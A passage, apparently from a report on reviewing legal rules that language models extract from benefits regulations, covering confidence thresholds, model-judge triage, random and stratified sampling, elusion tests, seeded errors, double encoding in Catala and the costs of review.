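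Whoever sets the threshold for human review has to test it again for each new kind of law. One model trained by Koniaris's team found 92 percent of the reporting duties in the original test, but only 68 percent of the 257 in a separate collection of financial rules. Different definitions of a reporting duty probably explain some of that gap, since most of the sentences that another of the team's models missed fell outside the team's own definition. Still, a threshold that worked on the first collection might be unsafe for the second.

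Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Among 4,000 records that it scores at 99 percent, about 40 are wrong, and a reviewer who reads only low-scoring records will see none of them. These errors are most likely where familiar wording makes the wrong reading seem natural, as when a model gives "unfit" the meaning it has in the work-registration rules.

Choosing rules by their scores doesn't catch omissions, because a rule that the model didn't extract has no record to score. The trained models in Koniaris's study missed between 12 and 33 of 263 duties. An agency could recover some omitted rules by asking experts to read the sentences that a model rejected with low confidence, but only if the software scores every sentence. If a model instead writes out the rules it finds and lists only ten of eleven student exemptions, the missing one has no score.

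*SAGE*, the September 2026 system for companies' internal guidelines, uses a model judge's scores instead of the extracting model's confidence. The judge scores each rule from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including clarity and completeness. If the lowest score is 4 or 5, the rule passes without human review; if it is 2 or 3, the rule goes to a person; and if it is 1, the rule is rejected. Rules that the model inferred rather than found in the text always go to a person, as do rules that seem to contradict others. Using the lowest score is better than using an average, as De Jure does, because a perfect score for clarity can't make up for a missing condition.

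The judge approved 71.4 percent of the 3,896 rules and sent 28.6 percent to people. To test it, experts labelled 300 rules without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.3 percent, and its precision was 0.941 and its recall 0.974. If these two figures refer to approvals, as seems likely from the share of rules the judge passes, they fit the following counts:

| | Experts would approve | Experts would hold back |
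|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 224 | 14 |
| Judge held back | 6 | 56 |

The judge therefore approved about a fifth of the rules that the experts would have held back. At the same rate, about 160 of the roughly 2,700 rules that passed without human review (after the system removed duplicates) would not have satisfied an expert. That may be acceptable for companies' data-labelling guidelines, which the team tested, but it would be far too many for rules that decide benefits.

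*SAGE* also uses the rules that reviewers approve without changes to adjust the judge over time. This is sensible if the reviewers read carefully. If they are behind and approve everything, *SAGE* adjusts the judge using rules they should have rejected, and the judge may then send them fewer such rules.

Records with low confidence deserve more attention, but a student exemption should get full review even when confidence is high. An agency that uses high confidence to take other rules out of full review still needs to find out how many errors get through.

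### What a clean sample proves

Manufacturers faced a similar problem when they couldn't inspect every item. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the number of defects doesn't exceed a preset limit.

Suppose reviewers read 300 records, drawn at random from 10,000, and find no errors. If 1 percent of all the records were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, and a higher error rate would make it smaller. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1 percent. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of records read gives approximately this bound.

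The sample can't rule out about 100 wrong records, or 1 percent of the 10,000, though there may be far fewer or none. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent, or 160 records. Reading the 300 records takes 25 to 40 hours, at 5 to 8 minutes each. To lower the bound to ten wrong records, the reviewers would have to read about 2,600 without finding an error, which would take 220 to 350 hours.

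The calculation assumes that every record had the same chance of selection, so it is not valid if the reviewers take the first 300 in the file or the vendor chooses them. It also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss 40 percent of errors, as people did in some of the experiments on rare targets, the bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent. An agency can measure the miss rate by seeding the queue with known errors.

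Repeating the test until a batch passes also makes the test unreliable. If 2 percent of the records in a batch are wrong, there is a 13 percent chance that a sample of 100 contains no errors. A manager who keeps drawing new samples from the same batch has a 51 percent chance of getting an error-free one within five attempts.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) analyses a related mistake in legal document review. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and other files for those relevant to the case. Lawyers use software to choose what to read, and often stop the first time an estimate from a sample reaches their target. If the target is half of the relevant documents, the paper's formula implies that a team with a sample of ten would on average stop after finding only about 45 percent, because it stops as soon as the estimate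 is high enough by chance. For rule records, the remedy is to fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance. If a batch fails, the agency should find the cause and correct the affected records before it draws another sample.

A single sample from the whole collection can also miss a small group with many errors. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 records come from scanned manuals and 10 percent of those are wrong, while the other 9,500 are all correct. A random sample of 300 records will contain about 15 from the scans and has a 22 percent chance of containing no errors.

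The agency can avoid this by stratifying, or dividing the records into groups and sampling each one separately. If it reads 150 records from the scanned manuals and 150 from the rest, it will almost certainly find errors in the first group and should expect about 15. The result for the second group is weaker, because 150 clean records are consistent with an error rate of up to 2 percent. The agency also has to calculate each group's total separately. Fifteen errors among the 150 scanned records suggest about 50 wrong records in that group. Dividing the 15 errors by all 300 records read would wrongly suggest 500 wrong records in the whole collection.

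Groups are useful when their error rates probably differ, as with scanned and digital sources, recently amended and older sections, or rules with and without cross-references. Grouping helps only if someone suspects the difference beforehand. An unexpected weakness, such as a model misreading one particular phrase, may affect a few records in every group.

### Searching the discarded passages

All of these samples consist of extracted records, so reviewers can't use them to find rules that the model skipped. To find those, the agency needs a discard sample, a random sample of passages from which the model extracted nothing. Legal document review has a similar method called an elusion test. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an organisation for specialists in the field, describes it as a random sample of the documents that nobody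 plans to review or hand over.

Suppose the machine found no rules in 20,000 passages. A reviewer reads 600 of them and finds 3 that contain a rule, a rate of 0.5 percent, which suggests about 100 missed passages in total. With only three cases, the estimate is very uncertain, and its two-sided 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 290. The one-sided upper bound used for the 300 clean records would be about 260 here. If the machine extracted rules from another 5,000 passages, its coverage is probably about 98 percent, but could be as low as 95 percent.

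Reading more passages narrows the range slowly. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among legal reviewers on samples of 2,399 documents, the size a standard formula gives for a 2 percent margin of error. A sample that large would take four times as much reading, and if it contained missed rules at the same rate, the range would be about 50 to 175. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), Grossman and Cormack warn that samples of this size can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

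Omissions in the passages that were not discarded are a bigger problem. If a model extracts ten of the eleven student exemptions, no sample of discarded passages will include the paragraph that contains them. Suppose a reviewer also reads 500 of the 5,000 passages that yielded at least one rule and finds something missing in 50. That suggests about 500 incomplete passages, in addition to the 100 from which the model extracted nothing. An agency that relied on the discard sample alone would overlook most of the passages with omissions.

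A study published by the law firm Redgrave LLP in June 2026 had a similar result. It compared two ways of searching about 45,000 documents from an archive on opioid marketing. A generative AI tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of lawyers' time. A team of 24 people using older software found 64 percent and took 1,123 hours. Only 29 percent of the documents the AI tool picked were relevant, though, compared with 39 percent of the team's.

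The team's own check did not detect this failure. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that a sample of the documents the older software had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the software reported that the review had found 100 percent of the relevant documents. The missing documents were among those that people had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant, and the software then learned from those mistakes. Only a random sample of the whole collection revealed the true figure.

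That figure is itself uncertain because it depends on one expert's reading of 1,000 documents. When he later saw the AI tool's reasons for 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed his mind about ten. Cameron points out that the expert's first reading had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, unless the tool had persuaded him wrongly. No second expert checked which was the case. Someone reading discarded passages can also miss relevant ones, so the number of missed rules found in a sample is better treated as a minimum.

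Courts have required a more thorough test. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), an order from a federal court in Illinois, required the test to include 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case had to read all 3,000 in a single set, without knowing which group each came from. The order also required the parties to consider how important the missed documents were, as well as how many there were. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a judge in New Jersey imposed the same method in 2025 in a dispute over insulin prices.

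The sampling method can change the estimate of how many relevant documents a review found. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical case in which sampling only the discarded documents gives an estimate of 76 percent, while sampling all three groups gives 37 percent. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but both percentages follow from the document counts in the example.

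The equivalent for extracted rules is to mix discarded passages with passages that yielded rules, and have a reviewer list every rule in each passage without seeing the machine's output. The agency then compares the reviewer's lists with the records. This takes longer than checking only the discarded passages, but it finds rules missed in both kinds of passage.

Hiding where each passage came from is important because people who know they are reading discards tend to find less. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed experienced barristers during a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurer (*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*). Reviewers had an incentive to mark few discarded documents as relevant, since that made the earlier review look better. When the original reviewers read the discards, the resulting estimate of the share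 of relevant documents the review had found was higher than that of a more complete test in five of six comparisons. In one, the estimates were 91 percent and 59 percent.

The test also has to cover every step that can lose a rule. Grossman and Cormack show how losses multiply across successive search methods. If a keyword search finds 70 percent of the relevant documents, software keeps 80 percent of those and people then recognise 75 percent of what remains, the whole process finds only 42 percent. In an extraction pipeline, a keyword filter might keep 90 percent of the passages with rules, and the model might extract rules from 90 percent of those. The pipeline would then cover 81 percent, but a sample drawn only from the passages that reached the model would suggest 90 percent. The sample therefore has to come from the original regulation, including everything the filter removed.

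### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Full review leaves errors behind too, and an agency can estimate how many if two people check the same records independently. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first had found. If that is the second reviewer's usual rate, then 15 is half of the total, and there are about 30 errors. The general formula is

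total ≈ (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together, the two reviewers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related technique to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find, and reports good results in simulations.

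The formula is sensitive to small changes. If the reviewers had 7 errors in common instead of 10, the estimate would be 43, and the number still undetected would rise from 5 to 15.

It also assumes that the reviewers work independently. If they discuss difficult records, they will find more of the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. If one reviewer concentrates on dates and the other on exceptions, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

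The most dangerous assumption is that all errors are about equally easy to find. Suppose the records also contain 30 errors like the misreading of "unfit", which neither reviewer can recognise without knowing the agency's guidance. Their counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, and the formula would still give 30, although the true total would be 60. The estimate covers only errors these reviewers can find, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a lawyer and a caseworker, makes them less likely to miss the same errors.

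Reviewers also have to agree on what an error is. In the Irish case, pairs of barristers read some of the same documents after the same briefing. Harbison and colleagues report that the pairs agreed on 97 percent of the documents for one topic but only 56 percent for another. When the team added a third reviewer to two of the difficult topics, the new reviewer disagreed with each of the original two about equally. If reviewers disagreed this much about rule records, a count of errors would partly measure differences of opinion. Many of those differences would be interpretive choices, which an official has to settle before anyone can count errors.

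### Is sampling fair to claimants?

An agency that samples 300 of 10,000 records and accepts the rest knows that as many as 100 may be wrong. This is a problem in benefits law because people have a legal right to the correct result. A student who loses food assistance because of one of those records isn't helped by the other 9,900 being right, and correcting the record later can't replace the meals a family has already missed.

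The usual reply is that reviewers also miss errors when they read everything, and that limited hours are better used where mistakes would do more harm. Suppose an agency has 400 hours to review 10,000 records. If it reviewed them all, each would get 2.4 minutes. It could instead use 300 hours to review the 1,200 riskiest records for 15 minutes each, 40 hours to review a sample of 300 others, and the remaining 60 hours to check for omissions and make corrections.

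The table compares the errors left in the existing records. It assumes that 5 percent of the riskiest records and 0.5 percent of the others are wrong, and that reviewers miss half the errors when hurried and a fifth when they have enough time.

| | Wrong before review | Left after reading everything quickly | Left after triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 riskiest records | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| 8,800 other records | 44 | 22 | about 43 |
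| Total | 104 | 52 | about 55 |

Triage leaves slightly more wrong records overall than having people sign off on every record, but far fewer in the rules that can cause someone to lose a benefit. If the agency has sorted the records well, most of the remaining errors will do little harm. The sample also lets the agency estimate how many errors remain, which it can't do from signatures alone.

This argument is good when time is truly limited, but it doesn't justify the limit. A large government could have people read 100,000 rules once for about $1 million. If it saves that money by reviewing only a sample of the rules that decide benefits, it has chosen to let claimants suffer for its errors.

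The argument also fails once a sample reveals errors. Before the reviewers read the 300 records, the agency can say it doesn't know of any wrong rule. If they find six errors, it knows the batch probably contains about 200, and correcting only six would leave it applying rules it has good reason to believe are wrong. It should stop using the affected kinds of record until someone has reviewed them all. If the agency can't review them all, a caseworker should decide those cases from the regulation.

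## How to organise the review

Once an agency has decided which records need full review, it still has to arrange the work so that reviewers find the errors. Thirteen of the fifteen bankruptcy teams got it wrong even though they had the statute and time to spare. Experiments support some of the arrangements below. Others are inferred from how people have failed, and the experiments described so far did not test them on officials who review a model's drafts.

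### Choosing the reviewers

Witt and colleagues conclude that a team encoding legislation needs, at a minimum, knowledge of the area of law, skill in statutory interpretation and programming expertise. A lawyer who works in that area can supply the first two, and a programmer can supply the third.

The team should also include someone who applies the rule every day, such as a caseworker. *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) warns that coders leave out exceptions that seem too obvious to write down. For example, a coder might encode a ban on running in a quiet area without saying that it doesn't concern people who are unable to run. The paper suggests giving particular team members the job of looking for such cases. A caseworker is suited to this job because they have dealt with cases like the student who works 10 hours one week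 and 30 the next. This recommendation is a judgement, because none of the experiments measured how many errors a caseworker would catch.

Job titles are a poor guide to who can do the work. Cristani and colleagues trained 30 people, 23 of them lawyers, in a formal notation for legal rules and gave them a trial exercise. Only 14 coded accurately enough to continue, and six of those rated their own legal expertise at 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. An agency should test candidates on a short provision before appointing them.

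### What reviewers see, and in what order

Each field of a record should appear beside the words it came from, since the Los Angeles students did well with a tool that quoted its evidence. The quotation should come from the official edition of the regulation, not the copy the model received. Otherwise a reviewer could miss whatever the model's copy left out, as De Jure's judge may have done with the fourth HIPAA factor.

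Definitions and cross-references should already be open on the screen, because a reviewer with 200 records to go will not look up every one.

The display can also help reviewers find omissions by highlighting each part of the source that no record cites. This works only if the citations are narrow. A citation to the whole of paragraph (b) would hide a missing exemption, but if each record cites only the exemption it covers, the display highlights the exemption for carers of a child aged 6 to 11 as the only line without a record.

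Reviewers should read the source and write notes on what it requires before they see the draft. For a rule with exceptions, a list of the exceptions and their thresholds may be enough. For a calculation, a few test cases with expected results are better. Writing first should reduce anchoring on the draft, but the bankruptcy experiment did not compare orders of work, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

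Software can help to produce test cases. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that runs a program on an imagined case, records which conditions decided the result, and then works out another case that would take a different path. The tool generated hundreds of thousands of distinct cases for programs based on French and US law in less than seven hours of computing time. A person still has to give the right answer for each case they use. And because the tool follows the paths in the program, it may never produce a case about a parent with an eight-year-old if the program has no path for one. The caseworker's own test cases have to cover situations the program leaves out.

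### Questions instead of an approval button

HUD's procedure made it much quicker to agree with the tool than to keep a section it had marked for deletion. A review screen for extracted rules should start with no answer selected, and accepting a record should take about as much effort as rejecting it. The screen could do this by asking the reviewer a specific question about each field.

| Field | Question for the reviewer | Answer for the student rule |
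|---|---|---|
| Rule type | Which words make this a duty, a prohibition, a permission or a definition? | "Shall be ineligible" for the student; "may" for the agency's averaging of hours |
| Who it binds | Who is only just outside the rule? | Someone enrolled slightly less than half-time |
| Conditions | Which number or qualifier would change a person's result? | "At least" half-time |
| Exceptions | How many does the source list, and is one enough? | Eleven, and any one is enough |
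| Dates | When did the source last change? | April 2019 |
| Source passage | Which other provisions does the rule depend on? | Among others, the section on an ineligible student's income |

Reviewers should answer before the screen shows the model's version of that field. Otherwise they can easily count the exceptions in the record and type that number. They may still start answering by rote, which is one reason to measure how many errors they catch.

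The evidence for question lists is indirect. The Los Angeles students had a checklist and found most of the defective cases, but they had the checklist both with and without the tool, so the study can't separate the checklist's effect from the effect of having more time than court staff.

### Encoding a provision twice

Double encoding suits the provisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Two people agree on a vocabulary, encode the provision independently, and then compare the results. A third person settles any differences they can't resolve.

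The vocabulary comes first because the three copyright coders' early disagreements were mostly about names. While working alone, they could consult their agreed list but not change it, so no one could redefine a term halfway through. Cristani and colleagues recommend a glossary with one approved term for each group of synonyms and antonyms. They also recommend that the team repeatedly revise the glossary and the code until errors fall below an acceptable level.

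Witt and colleagues advise coders to split the text finely at first, because a team can combine small conditions later. They could reconcile one coder's single condition for "research or study" with another's eight narrower ones by adding a rule that any of the eight satisfies the broad one. If both coders had used the broad condition, someone would have had to return to the Act to separate research from study. But restructuring a rule to fit the team's conventions can change its meaning, so the lawyer has to read the merged version again.

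The cause of a remaining difference determines how it should be resolved. The programmer can fix a difference in names, and rechecking the source will usually settle a plain mistake. If the coders have read an open term differently, only an official with authority over the programme should decide which reading to adopt.

A second encoding can expose such choices even years after a system goes into use. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes how researchers examined the software that calculates housing benefit in France. They had no access to its source code, so they wrote their own version from the law and discussed it with the ministry staff who draft the housing rules. They found three types of small programming choice that had gone unnoticed.

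### Lawyers and programmers at one screen

The French researchers built on Catala, a programming language for tax and benefits law that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in *Catala* (2021). Its logic lets a general rule hold unless an exception applies, which is how statutes usually work. In Catala, the student rule would be a general statement that half-time students are ineligible, followed by eleven exceptions. In an ordinary programming language, a programmer might combine these into one long condition that a lawyer would struggle to compare with the regulation.

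Programmers write Catala code article by article next to the legal text. According to OCaml's *catala* page, the compiler can then produce a document that lets lawyers rather than programmers certify the result. The same layout, with each rule next to its legal text, would suit rule records.

Merigoux and the lawyer Liane Huttner proposed in *Catala moving towards the future of legal expert systems* (2022) that lawyers and programmers develop Catala programs through pair programming, in which two people write code together at one screen. Working this way removes the handover that caused so much trouble in the bankruptcy experiment, because the programmer can immediately ask the lawyer about anything unclear.

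The evaluation in the 2021 paper included user studies and found that Catala could express complex parts of the US tax code and of French family benefits. This result concerns the language and doesn't establish that a pair makes fewer legal mistakes than two people working separately. A pair also loses the main advantage of double encoding, because people who confer throughout can persuade each other of the same misreading. It seems best for them to encode separately first and then reconcile their versions together.

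Pair programming is slow, so several teams have tried using language models to write the Catala code. *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024) reports that documentation and better prompts helped more programs compile, but that the models had many difficulties with tax provisions whose meaning depends on context.

A year later, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) got much better results in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*. They gave GPT-4.1 provisions of French law and the definitions that the code would need. The share of its output that was valid Catala rose from 2 percent without examples to 89 percent with sixteen worked examples in the prompt. Smaller models that they trained on existing Catala code reached 93 percent.

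Valid code follows the grammar of the language but can still misstate the law. Lorenzo and colleagues scored the output by its similarity to human-written code and did not run it on test cases. In one of the four outputs they discuss in detail, the model dropped an exception that began "except in the case of" and added a date condition that was not in the text. In two others, it gave wrong dates that were not in the provision. In the fourth, it wrote "on or before 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May", which lowered the score although the two mean the same.

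The team thinks such drafts are often far from good enough for a national tax system but may be good enough to help a pair of programmers, though it has not yet measured this. Models have improved a great deal since that assessment. But a pair that starts from a draft no longer has to work through every sentence to write the code, and that work was much of the value of pairing. The pair should therefore write its list of exceptions and its test cases before reading the draft, as a single reviewer would.

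*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes extending Catala with duties, permissions and time, using a language model for the translation, and leaving the reasoning to a small checker independent of the model. The proposal treats the translation as fallible, which is sensible because the checker would reason correctly even from a mistranslated rule, such as a student rule with ten exemptions, and would not correct the mistake.

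### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Datla and colleagues describe a protocol that an agency could adapt, although they used it to write the gold sets for Policy→Tests and not to review a model's drafts. Two people annotated each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The annotators first practised on a calibration set of 30 items, and the team rewrote the instructions that often led to disagreement. During the main work, 5 percent of each annotator's assignments were items that the senior reviewer had already settled. The annotators didn't know which ones, so the team could check whether anyone's standards were drifting.

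Hidden items reveal problems slowly. If they made up 5% of records, a reviewer who handles 60 records a week would see three of them, so it would take ten weeks to collect 30. An agency that wants an earlier warning has to use a higher share at the start.

Datla's team reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

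Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 records and each marks 10 as wrong, but only 4 records are marked by both. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, which is 88 percent. If each had marked 10 records at random, they would agree on 82 percent on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

The low kappa is more informative than the 88 percent agreement. The reviewers agreed on only four of the 16 records that at least one of them objected to. If each had marked half of the records as wrong, the same 88 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Because wrong records are usually rare, a vendor's "88 percent agreement" may mean very little. In the test of *SAGE*'s model judge, where experts would have held back nearly a quarter of the rules, 93 percent agreement gave a kappa of 0.81.

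Annotators of the Policy→Tests gold sets agreed well about which passages contained rules, but less well about the rules' content. Kappa was 0.83 for whether a passage contained a rule, 0.76 for whether anyone could test compliance with it, and 0.64 for the harm the rule guards against. For the actors a rule binds, where several answers can be right at once, Policy→Tests used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and got 0.63.

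Even these figures may be too favourable. For each of the four documents, the gold set contains exactly as many rules as the pipeline kept after merging, and Datla and colleagues don't explain why. If the annotators worked from the pipeline's output, they would have agreed partly because they started from the same draft. High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since two reviewers can make the same mistake, such as wrongly giving "unfit" its work-registration meaning.

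### Seeding the queue with errors

An agency can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by placing known errors in the queue. If reviewers find three-quarters of the planted errors, they have probably found about three-quarters of the real ones, provided the two are equally hard to spot. Dividing the number of real errors found by that share gives an estimate of the total number of real errors.

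In the following example, the agency plants 40 seeds among its records, half of them wrong numbers and half missing exceptions.

| Kind of error | Seeds planted | Seeds found | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 20 | 18 (90%) | 18 | 20 |
| Missing exception | 20 | 8 (40%) | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 24 | 35 |

About 11 real errors remain, and nine of them are missing exceptions. If the agency had planted only wrong numbers, it would have measured a catch rate of 90 percent. Dividing the 24 errors found by that rate gives a total of about 27, so the agency would have believed that only three remained. Such unrealistic seeds are tempting because changing a 20 to a 30 takes a few seconds, while removing an exception so that the record still reads naturally takes some thought. The best source of seeds is the model's own past mistakes, recreated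 in records that reviewers have already settled.

Twenty seeds of each kind give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent, so there could be 10 to 27 missing exceptions.

Seeding also changes the reviewers' performance it is meant to measure. It makes errors more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so reviewers may do worse once seeding stops. That is a reason to make it permanent. The agency also needs to list its seeds and have software remove every one before the records go into use, since a forgotten seed would become a real error with an official's approval.

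### After approval

For each interpretive choice in an approved record, a decision log should state the reading the agency adopted, who adopted it and when, and the alternative reading, example and guidance or advice that the official considered. *SAGE* already records every human decision against a permanent identifier for the rule. The log should also be public, so that a claimant's adviser can look up the kind of choices that the French researchers had to rebuild a benefits program to find. If the agency wants to keep its legal advice confidential, it can publish the reading without the advice.

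Each record should link to the dated version of the text it came from, so that software can flag the record when that text changes. The software should also flag every record that uses a changed definition. A reviewer then reads the new text afresh, because someone who looks only at the changed words may miss their effect on an exception two paragraphs later.

The log entry has to cite the relevant guidance as well as the regulation, and someone has to check whether the guidance has changed. The student section of the regulation has not changed since April 2019, but the FNS guidance on "unfit" came out in December 2024. An agency that watched only the text of the regulation would have missed it.

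Appeals are the other source of corrections. The agency should tag each appeal with the records that decided the case and send successful appeals to an official who can suspend a rule. Every successful appeal also becomes a test case. After correcting a rule, the agency should rerun all earlier test cases, because a change that fixes the rule for one person can make it wrong for another.

Repairing rules without checking them on other examples can make them worse. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model wrote and repaired rules for finding personal information in court decisions. When it repaired them without such a check, F1 for items such as dates and case numbers fell from 74 to 63. When the system accepted only repairs that passed a test on separate examples, F1 reached 84. With legal rules, however, the agency can't keep a reading that a tribunal has ruled wrong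 just because the correction fails some old tests. It has to find out whether the new rule or the old tests are mistaken.

### The student rule from start to finish

Suppose a state agency receives a model's draft of the student rule with three errors. The draft omits the exemption for carers of a child aged 6 to 11, requires the agency to average working hours, and uses the definition of "unfit" from the work-registration rules. The reviewers are a benefits lawyer, a programmer and a caseworker, and a policy official has the authority to settle open questions. The hours in the table are illustrative. Only the time for the reviewers' own records is based on a measurement, the eight minutes an experienced annotator needs per rule, which we multiplied by about fifteen rules.

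| Step | Who | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the text is current, open the cross-references and guidance, agree on terms | Lawyer, programmer and caseworker, 1 hour each | 3 |
| Write their own records from the regulation, without the draft | Lawyer and programmer separately, 2 hours each | 4 |
| Write about 20 test students with the expected results | Caseworker, 2 hours | 2 |
| Compare both sets of records with the draft, question by question | Lawyer and programmer together, 2 hours each | 4 |
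| Run the test students and trace any failures | Programmer and caseworker, 1 hour each | 2 |
| Settle differences and adopt readings | Official, 2 hours; lawyer, 1 hour | 3 |
| Write the log and link each record to its source | Lawyer and programmer, 1 hour each | 2 |
| Total | | 20 |

The reviewers have three chances to notice the missing exemption. The lawyer and the programmer have each listed eleven exemptions, while the draft has only ten, and one of the caseworker's test students has an eight-year-old and no child care. The pair should notice that the draft wrongly treats averaging as a duty when they look for the words that make it compulsory and find "may".

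The definition of "unfit" is the hardest of the three. The lawyer and the programmer might both make the same mistake as the model, so all three versions would match. The mistake is most likely to be caught in the first step, when someone opens the FNS guidance, or by the caseworker, who may remember a student who got help from a college disability office. The official then chooses a definition, because states have discretion here, and the choice goes into the log. If neither check happens, the error will remain after all seven steps.

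### Does this cost as much as writing the rule by hand?

One objection is that a team willing to spend 20 hours on one section could have written the rule itself. The best figures for comparison come from Cristani and colleagues, whose 14 coders encoded Italian criminal and private law at about four seconds per character, or two hours per 1,800-character page. Individual averages ranged from just under one hour to almost three hours per page. If the student section fills four such pages, one person could encode it in about eight hours.

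That person's code would still need checking. In the Italian experiment, 6 percent of the results were wrong on average. The number was probably kept down because the coders had passed a trial and the same group had prepared the test scenarios. If two people encoded the student section by hand and the other steps stayed the same, they would spend 16 hours instead of the four they spend on their own records. The total would be 32 hours instead of 20, so the model's draft saves a little over a third of the time.

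The saving may well be smaller for a whole code of law. Cristani and colleagues estimate that encoding the Italian Criminal Code would take 2,813 hours, with 485 spent writing the rules and the rest spent finding realistic cases, encoding them and running the tests. A model that wrote perfect rules without human help would save about a sixth of the work, unless it also helped with the cases.

The objection is largely right about provisions that need the whole procedure. For those, the better reason to use a model is that it provides a third reading, which may include an exemption that both people missed. The time is still well spent, because the procedure costs $2,000 at $100 an hour, while the expected loss from a faulty exemption for carers in the earlier example was $120,000. The procedure pays for itself if it has at least a one in sixty chance of catching that error.

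An agency can't review every record this way. Twenty hours for fifteen rules is 80 minutes each, and at that rate the 1,200 riskiest records in the earlier triage example would take 1,600 hours instead of 300. For most records in full review, a single reviewer will have to list the exceptions before opening the draft and then answer the questions, all in about 15 minutes. The agency saves more time on the records that people only sample.

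The agency can also record which step first exposed each error, to learn which steps are worth the time. If the model's draft never exposes a mistake in the reviewers' own records, it adds little as a third reading. The agency can stop having reviewers write their own records for a simple kind of rule if those records never expose a mistake in the draft and seeded errors confirm that reviewers would have noticed one. It can then spend those hours on exceptions.
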